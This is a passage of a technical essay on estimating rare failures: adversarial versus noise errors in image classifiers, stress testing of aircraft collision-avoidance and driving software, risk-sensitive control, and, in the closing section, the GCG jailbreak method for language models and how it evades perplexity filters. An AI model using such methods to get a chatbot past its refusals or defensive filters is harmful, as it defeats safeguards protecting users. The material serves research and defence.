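The boundary of a neural network isn't flat, so the formula could have been badly wrong. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength at which the network mislabelled 1 percent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. If the formula held exactly, the distance to the nearest error would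 be 2.33 times the noise strength. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance PGD found was close to this value. PGD can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller.

Two-dimensional slices through the space of pictures show why the formula works. Each slice contains the original picture, an error from random noise and an error from an attack. In the two slices presented as typical, both errors lie in the same connected region, which has a nearly straight edge. In one slice, the original is an ImageNet picture of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1 percent of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the attack found one at 0.189. In the CIFAR-10 slice, the formula predicts a distance of 0.081, and the attack found an error at 0.159.

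Different failures can involve different boundaries. When any wrong label was allowed, the attack changed the panda's label to "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, noise would produce the label "indri" 38 percent of the time. Either noise did often produce this label, or the region behind the boundary is narrow, like the small disc in the earlier example.

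Adversarial training caused the largest departure from the formula. In this method, developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels of the altered pictures. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested had its nearest errors further from the original pictures than its noise tolerance predicted, so a noise test would underestimate its resistance to attack. Training on noisy pictures also improved both noise tolerance and resistance to attack, but it improved noise tolerance more.

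Adversarial training made a network that reads handwritten MNIST digits robust to small changes in every pixel, apparently because it learned to treat each pixel as either black or white. But the network was less accurate than an ordinary one under random noise. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2 percent of digits correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. In "pepper" noise, which corrupts isolated pixels, the scores were 27.5 and 81.4 percent.

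### Are the two kinds of error one phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a network that makes errors in noise should be expected to have errors nearby. Part of their argument makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to any failure set whose probability μ in noise is below one half. The proportion of noisy pictures within a distance r of the failure set is at least

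Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

If a classifier has error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For an error rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.1, the median distance to an error is therefore at most 0.23. It reaches this limit when the boundary between correct answers and errors is flat. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, and found it close to the limit. These networks could not have become much more robust around noisy pictures without also making fewer errors in noise.

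The inequality applies to noisy pictures, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. A network could fail on everything more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and on nothing closer. Noise of σ = 0.1 would make it fail 1 percent of the time, and half of the noisy pictures would be within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. But an attacker who starts from the clean picture would have to move it by 5.71 instead of 0.23. The claim that clean pictures are also close to errors therefore depends on the measurements.

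Researchers can use this connection to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that others had already shown to be ineffective against attacks, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test takes little compute and would have given an early warning. It can also give a false alarm, since the MNIST network did resist the attacks it was trained for.

Gaussian noise is also only one possible reference distribution. On pictures with severely reduced contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 55 percent of the time and the ordinary one 86 percent. An ImageNet network trained on noise was right about 57 percent of the time on pictures with very strong noise, but only 10 percent of the time after the same noisy pictures were JPEG-compressed, a change a person would barely notice.

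### Attackers with other budgets

With a flat boundary, an attacker who must limit the largest change to any single pixel value does best by changing every value by the same amount, up or down depending on which helps. In the CIFAR-10 example, if the network's sensitivity to the different values follows a bell curve, a change of about 0.005 to every value is enough, which is little more than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The instanton's largest changes are to the most sensitive values, and some are about three times as large as the attacker's.

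An attacker with a sticker can change a few pixels a lot. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 colour values. If these behave like a random choice of directions, the rule from Fawzi and colleagues gives a length of about 1.5 for the shortest change within the patch that causes an error, more than six times the length of the instanton. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it by one pixel can be a very large change by any of these measures, though a person would hardly see the difference.

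Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need imperceptible changes and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video, but can crop the picture heavily because viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. An attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this "test set attack" easier.

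To illustrate the argument, they attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network that nobody had yet broken within the usual limit on pixel changes. Changing only the background, with the digit still legible, defeated it every time. Drawing a line at a random angle across the picture also worked well, fooling the network within about six attempts for half of the digits. The line attack requires no knowledge of the network. It is a random test using a distribution the attacker chose, so its success depends on how likely the network is to fail under that distribution.

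Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much the volume of the failure set matters. They suggest that a classifier with more errors should be easier to attack. He replies that, for security, it matters more whether an attacker can easily find and reuse an error. A simple gradient attack produces one altered picture for each original. The set of these pictures has zero volume, yet most of them fool an undefended network.

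Gilmer worked on both this paper and the one with Ford, and their findings are compatible. Errors under random noise may explain why tiny adversarial changes can fool a network, but a network that withstands every tiny change can still be easy to fool with a large one.

### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The flat-boundary formula can turn a distance into a probability only if the boundary is flat. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates small probabilities without this assumption. It uses multilevel splitting, a form of the method that researchers also apply to quantum codes. The paper's version keeps the noise fixed and approaches failure through a series of increasingly near misses, rather than lowering the noise in steps.

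Each noisy picture's score is the network's highest output for a wrong label minus its output for the correct one. A score of zero or more is a failure. The method starts with 10,000 noisy copies of a picture and keeps the highest-scoring 10%. The lowest score among these becomes the first level, which a random noisy copy reaches with a probability of about 0.1. The method then duplicates the copies it kept to get back to 10,000 and gives each one 1,000 small random moves. It accepts moves in a way that preserves the noise distribution and rejects any that would take the score below the level. This produces a new sample of noisy pictures at or above that level. The highest-scoring 10% of them set the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches zero. Multiplying together the proportion of copies that reached the level in each round gives the probability of failure.

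Estimating a probability of 10⁻²⁰ takes about 20 rounds, or some 200 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need more than 10²⁰ runs. If no failure exists, the rounds would never end, so the method stops once its estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and reports zero.

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already established that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight. On a much larger image network with about two million parameters, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. The method also showed that training an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel began to reduce its robustness to random changes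 of up to 0.3 after about 20 passes through the data.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) develops the approach into a statistical test of whether the failure probability is below a chosen limit, with guarantees that hold for finite samples. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradients to make estimation more efficient.

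### Current vision models

The gap between noise and attack is just as wide in newer networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks, including vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the older ResNet-18 design and the transformer ViT-Base. Noise and attack both change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

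| Network and training | Correct on original pictures | Still correct in noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, with noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |
| ViT-Base, ordinary | 98.3% | 98.9% | 0% |
| ViT-Base, with noise | 98.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| ViT-Base, adversarial | 87.4% | 99.7% | 42.6% |

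A nearly flat boundary would produce scores like these. Random changes of up to 8/255 have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a boundary only 0.042 away keeps the error rate in noise to 1 percent. An attacker who can change every value crosses that distance with changes of about 0.25/255, roughly a thirtieth of the budget. Training with noise only has to move the boundary past 0.042, which leaves the picture well within the attacker's reach. Ford and colleagues saw some benefit from noise training because their noise was up to 20 times as strong and because they measured the distance to the nearest error, which can grow several times over before a score at a fixed budget rises above zero.

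*PRBench* also covers a method from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) that trains a network to withstand most small changes to its input instead of all of them. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 98.7 percent of its predictions correct under random noise but scored 0 percent under the strongest attack.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for special training against noise, since adversarial training improves both scores. But their noise score counts only pictures that the network labelled correctly without noise. Multiplying it by the accuracy on original pictures gives a rough overall score in noise. For ResNet-18, this is 93 percent with ordinary training and 84 percent with adversarial training, so adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents when noise is this weak. With noise almost four times as strong, up to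 0.12 per value, the overall scores are about 45 percent with ordinary training and 80 percent with adversarial training. The benchmark also tests only 100 noisy copies of each picture, so it would usually miss a failure that happens once in a thousand copies.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, connect noise and attack through exponential tilting. They tilt Gaussian noise using the network's loss as the score. The loss grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct label, and sampling from the tilted distribution gives adversarial examples. In their experiments, training on these examples, with less weight on the most extreme ones, improved robustness to noise.

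They also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure, expressed with a KL divergence. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the average loss under noise divided by the smallest loss at which the network can fail. That smallest loss is about 0.69 when two labels tie. Guaranteeing fewer than one failure in a million would require an average loss below 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is more useful as a training target than as a safety guarantee.

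### Matching the measurement to the threat

For a camera with a noisy sensor, the probability of failure is the right measurement, as long as the test noise resembles the noise in actual use. Webb and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer deciding whether a self-driving car's vision system is safe to deploy. Perfect robustness is unattainable, but a failure rate below an agreed limit may be acceptable. Ordinary sampling is enough if the limit is one in a thousand, but splitting becomes necessary when the limit is far lower.

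Distance is the better measurement when an attacker knows the network and can edit its input directly. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, and they warn that their method can miss the nearest failure if its probability is below the stopping threshold. The distance has to be measured in the same terms as the limit on the attacker's changes. Euclidean distance is of little use for judging the risk from stickers on a sign, and neither measurement accounts for someone knocking the sign over.

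Some attackers know nothing about the network but can keep trying. Their chance of success depends on how often the network fails and how many attempts they get. If random changes fool the network 1 percent of the time, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of success. If they fool it one time in a million, it takes about 690,000. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited picture, which would limit that attacker to one attempt.

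## Collision-avoidance and driving systems in simulation

An image classifier can fail on a single picture, but a car or an aircraft more often fails because of a sequence of small events, such as a late reaction followed by a turn at the wrong moment. The varying quantity x is then a whole path of disturbances, and engineers search for dangerous paths by running the vehicle's control software in a simulator.

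*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks. The failure set A now contains the paths on which the system breaks its specification, and p(x) is the probability density of a path.

- Falsification: find any x in A.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the x in A with the highest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate P(A).

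An attacker only needs to find some failure (falsification), while most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable one (the instanton). Falsification alone can be uninformative, because a simulator can almost always produce a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so engineers also want to know how likely a failure is.

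### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, the method Lee and colleagues describe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program controls the disturbances, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles, instead of learning to control the vehicle as it usually would. The vehicle's software stays fixed.

At each time step t, the learner picks a disturbance xₜ. The simulator applies it, lets the vehicle's software respond, and reports how likely that disturbance was in the current state sₜ. The learner receives the logarithm of this likelihood as a reward. At the end of the run, it also receives a fixed bonus R if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance d if it didn't. The total is

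G = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R after a failure, or Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d otherwise

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so the sum is the log density of the whole path. If the bonus for failure is large enough, any failure scores higher than any near miss. The bonus does not increase with the severity of the crash, so the learner is rewarded first for finding a failure and then for finding more likely versions of it.

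This is a search for an instanton. If each disturbance xₜ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ε, its log density is −xₜ²/(2ε) plus a constant. Among failures of equal duration, the one with the highest reward therefore has the smallest Σ ½xₜ², the discrete-time Freidlin-Wentzell action.

Removing the log-likelihood from the reward makes the search adversarial. Every failure then earns the same bonus, however unlikely the disturbances that caused it, and the learner can use any disturbance the simulator allows.

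The likelihood term can also make failures harder to find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that a learner may settle for ordinary disturbances and never reach a failure. A reward based on miss distance counteracts this by favoring near misses, but engineers can't always define a useful distance. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, they found failures without the miss distance by using Go-Explore, an algorithm for problems where rewards give little guidance.

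The survey by Corso and colleagues also gives the option of minimizing c(x) − λp(x), where c(x) measures how safe the run x was, p(x) is its likelihood, and λ sets the weight of that likelihood. Since the density of a long path can be as low as 10⁻¹⁷, the second term has almost no effect unless λ is very large. Replacing p(x) with its logarithm avoids this problem.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

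Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it, and Lee and colleagues tested prototypes. They counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

The prototype was a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the learner chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator rather than disturbances directly. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the learner could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation. The learner used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm also used in game-playing programs, to select which continuations to explore.

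For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. The disturbances were the pilots' choices about how to fly when no instruction applied. Each search used 2,000 runs of up to 50 one-second steps. Because each seed produces a random draw from the traffic model, a search of this size would seldom try a disturbance with a probability far below one in 100,000 per step. It is better suited to finding failures that build up from several moderately unusual choices than those that require a single very rare choice.

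The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, which started from an artificial star-shaped arrangement.

These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, and they greatly overstate the danger. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with a later version of ACAS X and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS.

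The paths showed how near-collisions could happen. In one, a pilot received an ACAS X instruction to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the pilot's five-second delay. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and ACAS X reversed its instruction too late. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Lee and colleagues found that most near-collisions had several causes, as this one did.

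In other paths, a pilot flew against the instruction before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think that sudden manoeuvres of this kind are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. A search for the most likely failure inherits any such error in the reference distribution. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would help in these cases but would also produce more alerts in encounters that were never dangerous.

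The clearest design fault appeared in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, with messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others move around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the system told all three pilots to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

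### Failures in one system but not the other

Replacing TCAS with ACAS X could introduce failures that TCAS would have prevented. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues look for these failures by running two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with TCAS and one with ACAS X. The disturbances are identical until the two systems give different instructions. The learner receives a bonus if a near-collision occurs with ACAS X and an equal penalty if one occurs with TCAS.

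In the later study, Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Fails | Succeeds | Paths with a near-collision | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Several paths can come from the same encounter, so comparing the number of encounters is fairer. If each encounter were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The evidence that ACAS X is safer comes mainly from the millions of random simulations.

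The differential search was more useful for showing each system's weaknesses. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts partly by alerting later, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed an instruction just as two aircraft were crossing in altitude. In one case, the pilots reacted so slowly that they followed each instruction after the aircraft had swapped places, and the aircraft crossed three times before the near-collision.

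However, the differential reward doesn't only push the learner toward the most likely failure. Once ACAS X has failed and TCAS has succeeded, the learner can still earn more reward by increasing the distance by which the aircraft miss each other under TCAS. If the simulator measures that distance in feet, ten extra feet add as much reward as making the disturbances about 150 times as likely in both copies.

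### A car approaching a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The learner controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's sensor readings of their position and speed. The car's software was simple because the aim was to demonstrate the test.

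A study compared tree search with a neural network trained to choose the disturbances. In the first scene, with one pedestrian close to the road, tree search needed 491 million simulator steps and the network needed 800,000. The network's path also scored better, at −62 against −131, where zero would mean no disturbance. About half of tree search's penalty came from tiny sensor errors that it had failed to eliminate. The failure path that a search returns is therefore not necessarily the most likely one.

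In the second scene, the pedestrian started two metres further back, and the network's path scored −1.7. The pedestrian kept walking at a normal pace and was hit because the software ignored anyone who wasn't yet in the road. Almost nothing unlikely had to happen for this failure to occur, and it suggested an obvious repair, which was to make the software account for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In each of the other two scenes, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the collision gave engineers no hint about how to improve the car.

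*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures that the original method returned involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. With an added reward for failures that differed from earlier ones, the method still returned 15 of this kind, but also four in which the car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed the first too closely.

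In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken formal rules about safe distances and braking. The search then found cases in which sensor errors stopped the car from braking for someone directly in front of it. The goal was still to find the most likely failure, but within a smaller set of failures. The reward for variety changes that goal, because the learner accepts somewhat less likely failures in order to find new kinds. This can help engineers who need to know about more than one failure region.

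Both driving studies also replaced the log-likelihood with a simpler penalty based on M, the distance of a disturbance from its average value, in units of its usual spread. For Gaussian disturbances, the correct penalty is M²/2. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used log(1 + M), and Corso, Du and colleagues used M.

The choice of penalty matters when the learner can spread a push over time. Ten pushes of size 1 have a total Gaussian penalty of 5, and one push of size 10 has a penalty of 50. With M, both penalties are 10. With log(1 + M), they are 6.9 and 2.4, so the single large push is penalised less even though it is vastly less likely under the Gaussian model. The paths that these studies found may be plausible failures, but their rewards don't define the instanton of the Gaussian model.

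Later work covers more complicated traffic. *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles* (2024) extends the method to roads with several lanes, where vehicles can also move sideways. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to drive one car so that the cars behind it crash while it stays safe. The cars under test use adaptive cruise control and can change lanes on the multi-lane road.

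Chang and colleagues use a reward with no likelihood term, so the trained driver is an attacker. After training, they use a KL divergence to measure how far its behaviour differs from a normal driver's. On the multi-lane road, the attacker found about 155 failures per 1,000 samples, compared with 118 for a method that adjusts random sampling towards failures. In a single-lane line of cars, the attacker found 104 and the sampling method found 528.

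Chang and colleagues conclude that the policy finds more realistic failures, because its average KL divergence was lower in both settings. On the multi-lane road, its average was 0.009, compared with 0.087, but the standard deviations over four runs were 0.17 and 0.15, so the difference could easily be chance. The divergence also compares summaries, such as the proportion of hard steering and the time spent outside a lane, so two drivers can match even if one of them makes a very unusual manoeuvre at the decisive moment.

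### A theorem that replaces noise with an opponent

The searches above keep the vehicle's software fixed. Designers who are still choosing the software have a harder problem, because each change to it can change the worst disturbance. One way to choose is risk-sensitive control, which minimizes the average of an exponential of the cost function, so rare but very bad outcomes count for much more than in an ordinary average.

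Suppose that a system's state Y follows

dY = b(Y, a) dt + √ε dW

where a is the controller's action, b is the resulting motion and W is random noise. Let φ(Y) be the cost of the whole path. The designer chooses a to minimize

Vₑ = ε log E[exp(φ(Y)/ε)]

where E is the average over the noise. Criens and Nendel (2026), in *A Small-Noise Analysis of Controlled Functional Differential Equations with Gaussian Noise*, prove that as ε goes to zero, the smallest achievable Vₑ approaches the value of a game without randomness. An opponent adds a push u to the motion, so that dY/dt = b(Y, a) + u. The controller tries to minimize, and the opponent to maximize,

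φ(Y) − ½ ∫ |u|² dt

The opponent chooses a push u to maximize the cost φ minus the push's energy, ½∫|u|² dt. Noise resembles a given push with probability of about exp(−½∫|u|² dt/ε), and the resulting path contributes exp(φ/ε) to the average. By Laplace's principle, the opponent's best push therefore dominates the average as ε shrinks.

In a small example that uses a formula from the paper, an object starts at position 1, and the controller can move it at a speed of up to 1 for half a unit of time. The cost is half the square of the final position, with a high cap. Without noise, the object reaches 0.5 and the cost is 0.125. The opponent does best by pushing it back to 1, which raises the cost to 0.5 and uses 0.25 of energy. The value of the game is the cost minus this energy, or 0.25. Minimizing the ordinary average cost would give 0.125 in the limit, because vanishing noise would hardly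 affect the average.

The theorem requires additive Gaussian noise and a cost that is bounded and uniformly continuous. The system's motion must not depend on the future or react too abruptly to changes in its path. The noise may have memory, in which case a different measure of energy replaces the integral.

The value of the game can also depend on which player responds to the other. The theorem guarantees only that the limit lies between the two resulting values, so it determines the limit exactly when they are equal. Criens and Nendel prove that they are equal under certain convexity conditions, and describe other methods for cases where those conditions fail.

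The idea of an opponent is much older than this version of the theorem. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, trace it to work by Jacobson and credit Glover and Doyle with connecting risk-sensitive control to robust control, which deals with systems whose exact behaviour is unknown. H-infinity control, a form of robust control, keeps the energy of a system's errors below a fixed multiple of the energy of any disturbance. In the example above, such a limit matters if the object moves for more than one unit of time. The cost caused by a large push then grows faster than the push's energy, and only the cap on the cost stops the opponent from pushing harder.

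The same reasoning suggests that, when noise is weak, the design least likely to fail is the one whose lowest-energy failure requires the most energy. The theorem doesn't prove this directly, because it assumes a continuous penalty, and a penalty for failure jumps at the moment of failure. But it explains why a design that withstands a strong imaginary opponent can also withstand random noise well. A real attacker may face limits very different from a bound on the energy ½∫|u|² dt. If an attacker can falsify one sensor completely but can't touch the others, a design based on that energy may leave the sensor poorly protected.

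### Fraudsters and attacks on sensors

El-Awady (2021), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Adversarial Learning in a Financial Environment*, applied the method to a disturbance chosen by a person. The study tests a simplified detector of credit card fraud that combines business rules with a linear regression trained on past payments. The learner plays a fraudster and searches for the most likely path to a successful fraud. El-Awady relates this path to the limits of the classifier.

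The meaning of "most likely" depends on the reference distribution, p. If p describes payments by honest customers, a high likelihood means that the fraud looks ordinary, but it doesn't estimate how often anyone will attempt it. The likelihood can still reflect a fraudster's risk of being investigated, because a bank that investigates unusual payments gives fraudsters a reason to imitate normal ones. The most likely path and the fraudster's choice will then be similar if the bank's standard for "unusual" matches p.

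If p instead describes past frauds, it estimates what fraudsters have been doing under the existing defences. A new kind of fraud has a low likelihood under this distribution, but it can become common soon after someone discovers it works. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that research on fraud detection has concentrated on the statistics of fraud and neglected fraudsters who adapt. It presents a reinforcement-learning attack that was the most effective of the attacks in its experiments.

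Random faults and deliberate attacks can also combine. *AST-SafeSec* (2023) adds an attack to the randomly varying sensors of a simulated autonomous vehicle. It searches for incidents caused by the interaction between the faults and the attack, and for the most likely path to each.

Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a sensor fault from maintenance records, but an attack has no comparable frequency. Multiplying the two likelihoods would make a dangerous combination look safe merely because someone had assigned the attack a low probability. It would be clearer to specify what the attacker can do, assume the attacker chooses the most harmful option, and then estimate how likely the faults needed for a failure are.

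Even that probability must be interpreted carefully if the attacker can wait. Suppose an attack works only during a fault that each car has once in 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars on the road, such a fault occurs about once an hour. An attacker who can detect faults and reach any car in the fleet will soon have an opportunity. The rarity of the fault does protect against an attacker who has to target one particular car at a fixed time.

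## Gradient-based jailbreak search compared with instanton search

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model answer one anyway. The failure set contains all such prompts. The best-known automatic attack on chatbots works without disguising its prompts as ordinary ones. A search guided by gradients can find members of the failure set, but it may not find the most likely one.

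Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It appends a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), called a suffix, to a harmful request and improves the suffix step by step. Its objective is to minimize

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the whole prompt and y is a short opening in which the model agrees to the request. A model that has begun to comply usually carries on. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change a prompt by a tiny amount as one can a picture. GCG therefore uses the gradient of L only to rank possible token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the promising ones and keeps the best.

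An instanton search would instead minimize −log P(x) over the failure set, where P is the reference distribution of prompts. GCG also minimizes a negative log-probability, but of the answer given the prompt rather than of the prompt itself.

### The missing cost

*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) notes that GCG's loss does not constrain the suffix's fluency. How much this matters depends on how much less likely gibberish is than readable text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token in nats. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, about as hard for a language model to predict as a fair draw from 20 options.

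Suppose a language model stands in for P, and consider two made-up suffixes. The first has twenty tokens, each as improbable under the model as a uniform draw from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its negative log-probability is 20 × ln 50,000, or about 216 nats. The second has forty fluent tokens at perplexity 20, which gives 40 × ln 20, or about 120 nats. The fluent suffix is twice as long but about e^96 times more likely, a 42-digit factor. If both make the compliant opening equally probable, GCG's objective gives them the same score.

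The gibberish can also score better on GCG's objective. Suppose the gibberish produces the opening 99 percent of the time and the readable suffix only 10 percent. GCG's loss is then 2.3 nats lower for the gibberish. The loss doesn't include log-probability under P, which is 96 nats lower for the gibberish. GCG fixes the number of tokens in advance, so length is part of its attack budget. With the length set to twenty tokens, it couldn't return the readable suffix.

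### Searching past the edge of the failure set

With a continuous cost, the instanton usually lies on the edge of the failure set, because points further inside have a higher cost. GCG's loss keeps falling beyond the edge. Once this loss, L, is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the whole opening has a probability above one half, and so does each of its tokens. A model that always outputs its most likely token will then produce the opening, and lowering L further does not change it.

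*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect of optimizing one suffix for many requests. Requests that the suffix already unlocks still add to the average loss, so the search keeps optimizing for them and does too little for harder requests.

Optimizing a suffix for longer can also make it less effective on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on others as the search ran. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the original four continued to improve slightly. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting.

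Some versions of GCG do stop early. The one used in *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) ends the search as soon as the model's answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. It stops near the edge of a substitute failure set, since an answer without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. The compliant opening is also an imperfect substitute. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, often gave the opening and then immediately refused.

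### One local minimum among many

The decoder searches described earlier needed many restarts because they got stuck in local minima. GCG has the same problem. It changes one token at a time and always takes the best of the swaps it has tested, so it is unlikely to reach a better suffix if every route there first raises the loss.

Xiao and colleagues replaced one long GCG run with several short ones, then continued the most promising, keeping the total number of steps the same. Success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they optimized against, rose from 43.7 to 78.7 percent. Part of the gain came from a better rule for choosing among suffixes. When they used that rule to decide which runs to continue but not to pick the final suffix, success was 55.0 percent. They also found that long runs could end with a loss far above the lowest attainable, which is more direct evidence of local minima.

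*ADAPT* (2026) reports the same behaviour in work unrelated to jailbreaks. It uses GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Runs from the same starting text often reached substantially different activations, because GCG randomly selects which token swaps to test. The starting text also mattered, with text written by a language model giving better results than random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

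A cleaner test uses a problem with a known solution. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms, partly by practising on making a model output a random sequence of tokens. A plain instruction to repeat the sequence can do this, and the length limit left room for one. Only one agent, running on GPT-5.5, rediscovered that strategy. The searches could lower the loss far without finding that readable instruction.

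For the decoder, an algebraic check showed that the search had reached true local minima. GCG tests only a sample of the possible token swaps at each step, so it does not confirm that its final suffix is a local minimum.

### What the suffixes look like

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes, or 10.3 nats per token. Drawing tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 10.8 nats per token, so the gibberish in the illustration is realistic. Suffixes from the paper's own method had a median perplexity of 23, or 3.1 nats per token.

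This large difference makes standard GCG easy to detect. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tested a filter that blocks any prompt with a higher perplexity than every standard user query, and GCG's success rate fell to zero. But an attacker who knows about the filter can adapt the attack to evade it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried such adaptive attacks early on with little success, which Boreiko and colleagues say created a false sense of security.

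Boreiko and colleagues built a filter by counting how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. They set its threshold so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text passes. The filter stopped plain GCG almost completely. When they restricted GCG to token swaps that pass the filter, its average success rate across ten models was 24 percent, compared with 28 percent without a filter. Adapting a gradient-free random search to the filter lowered its success rate from 89 to 82 percent.

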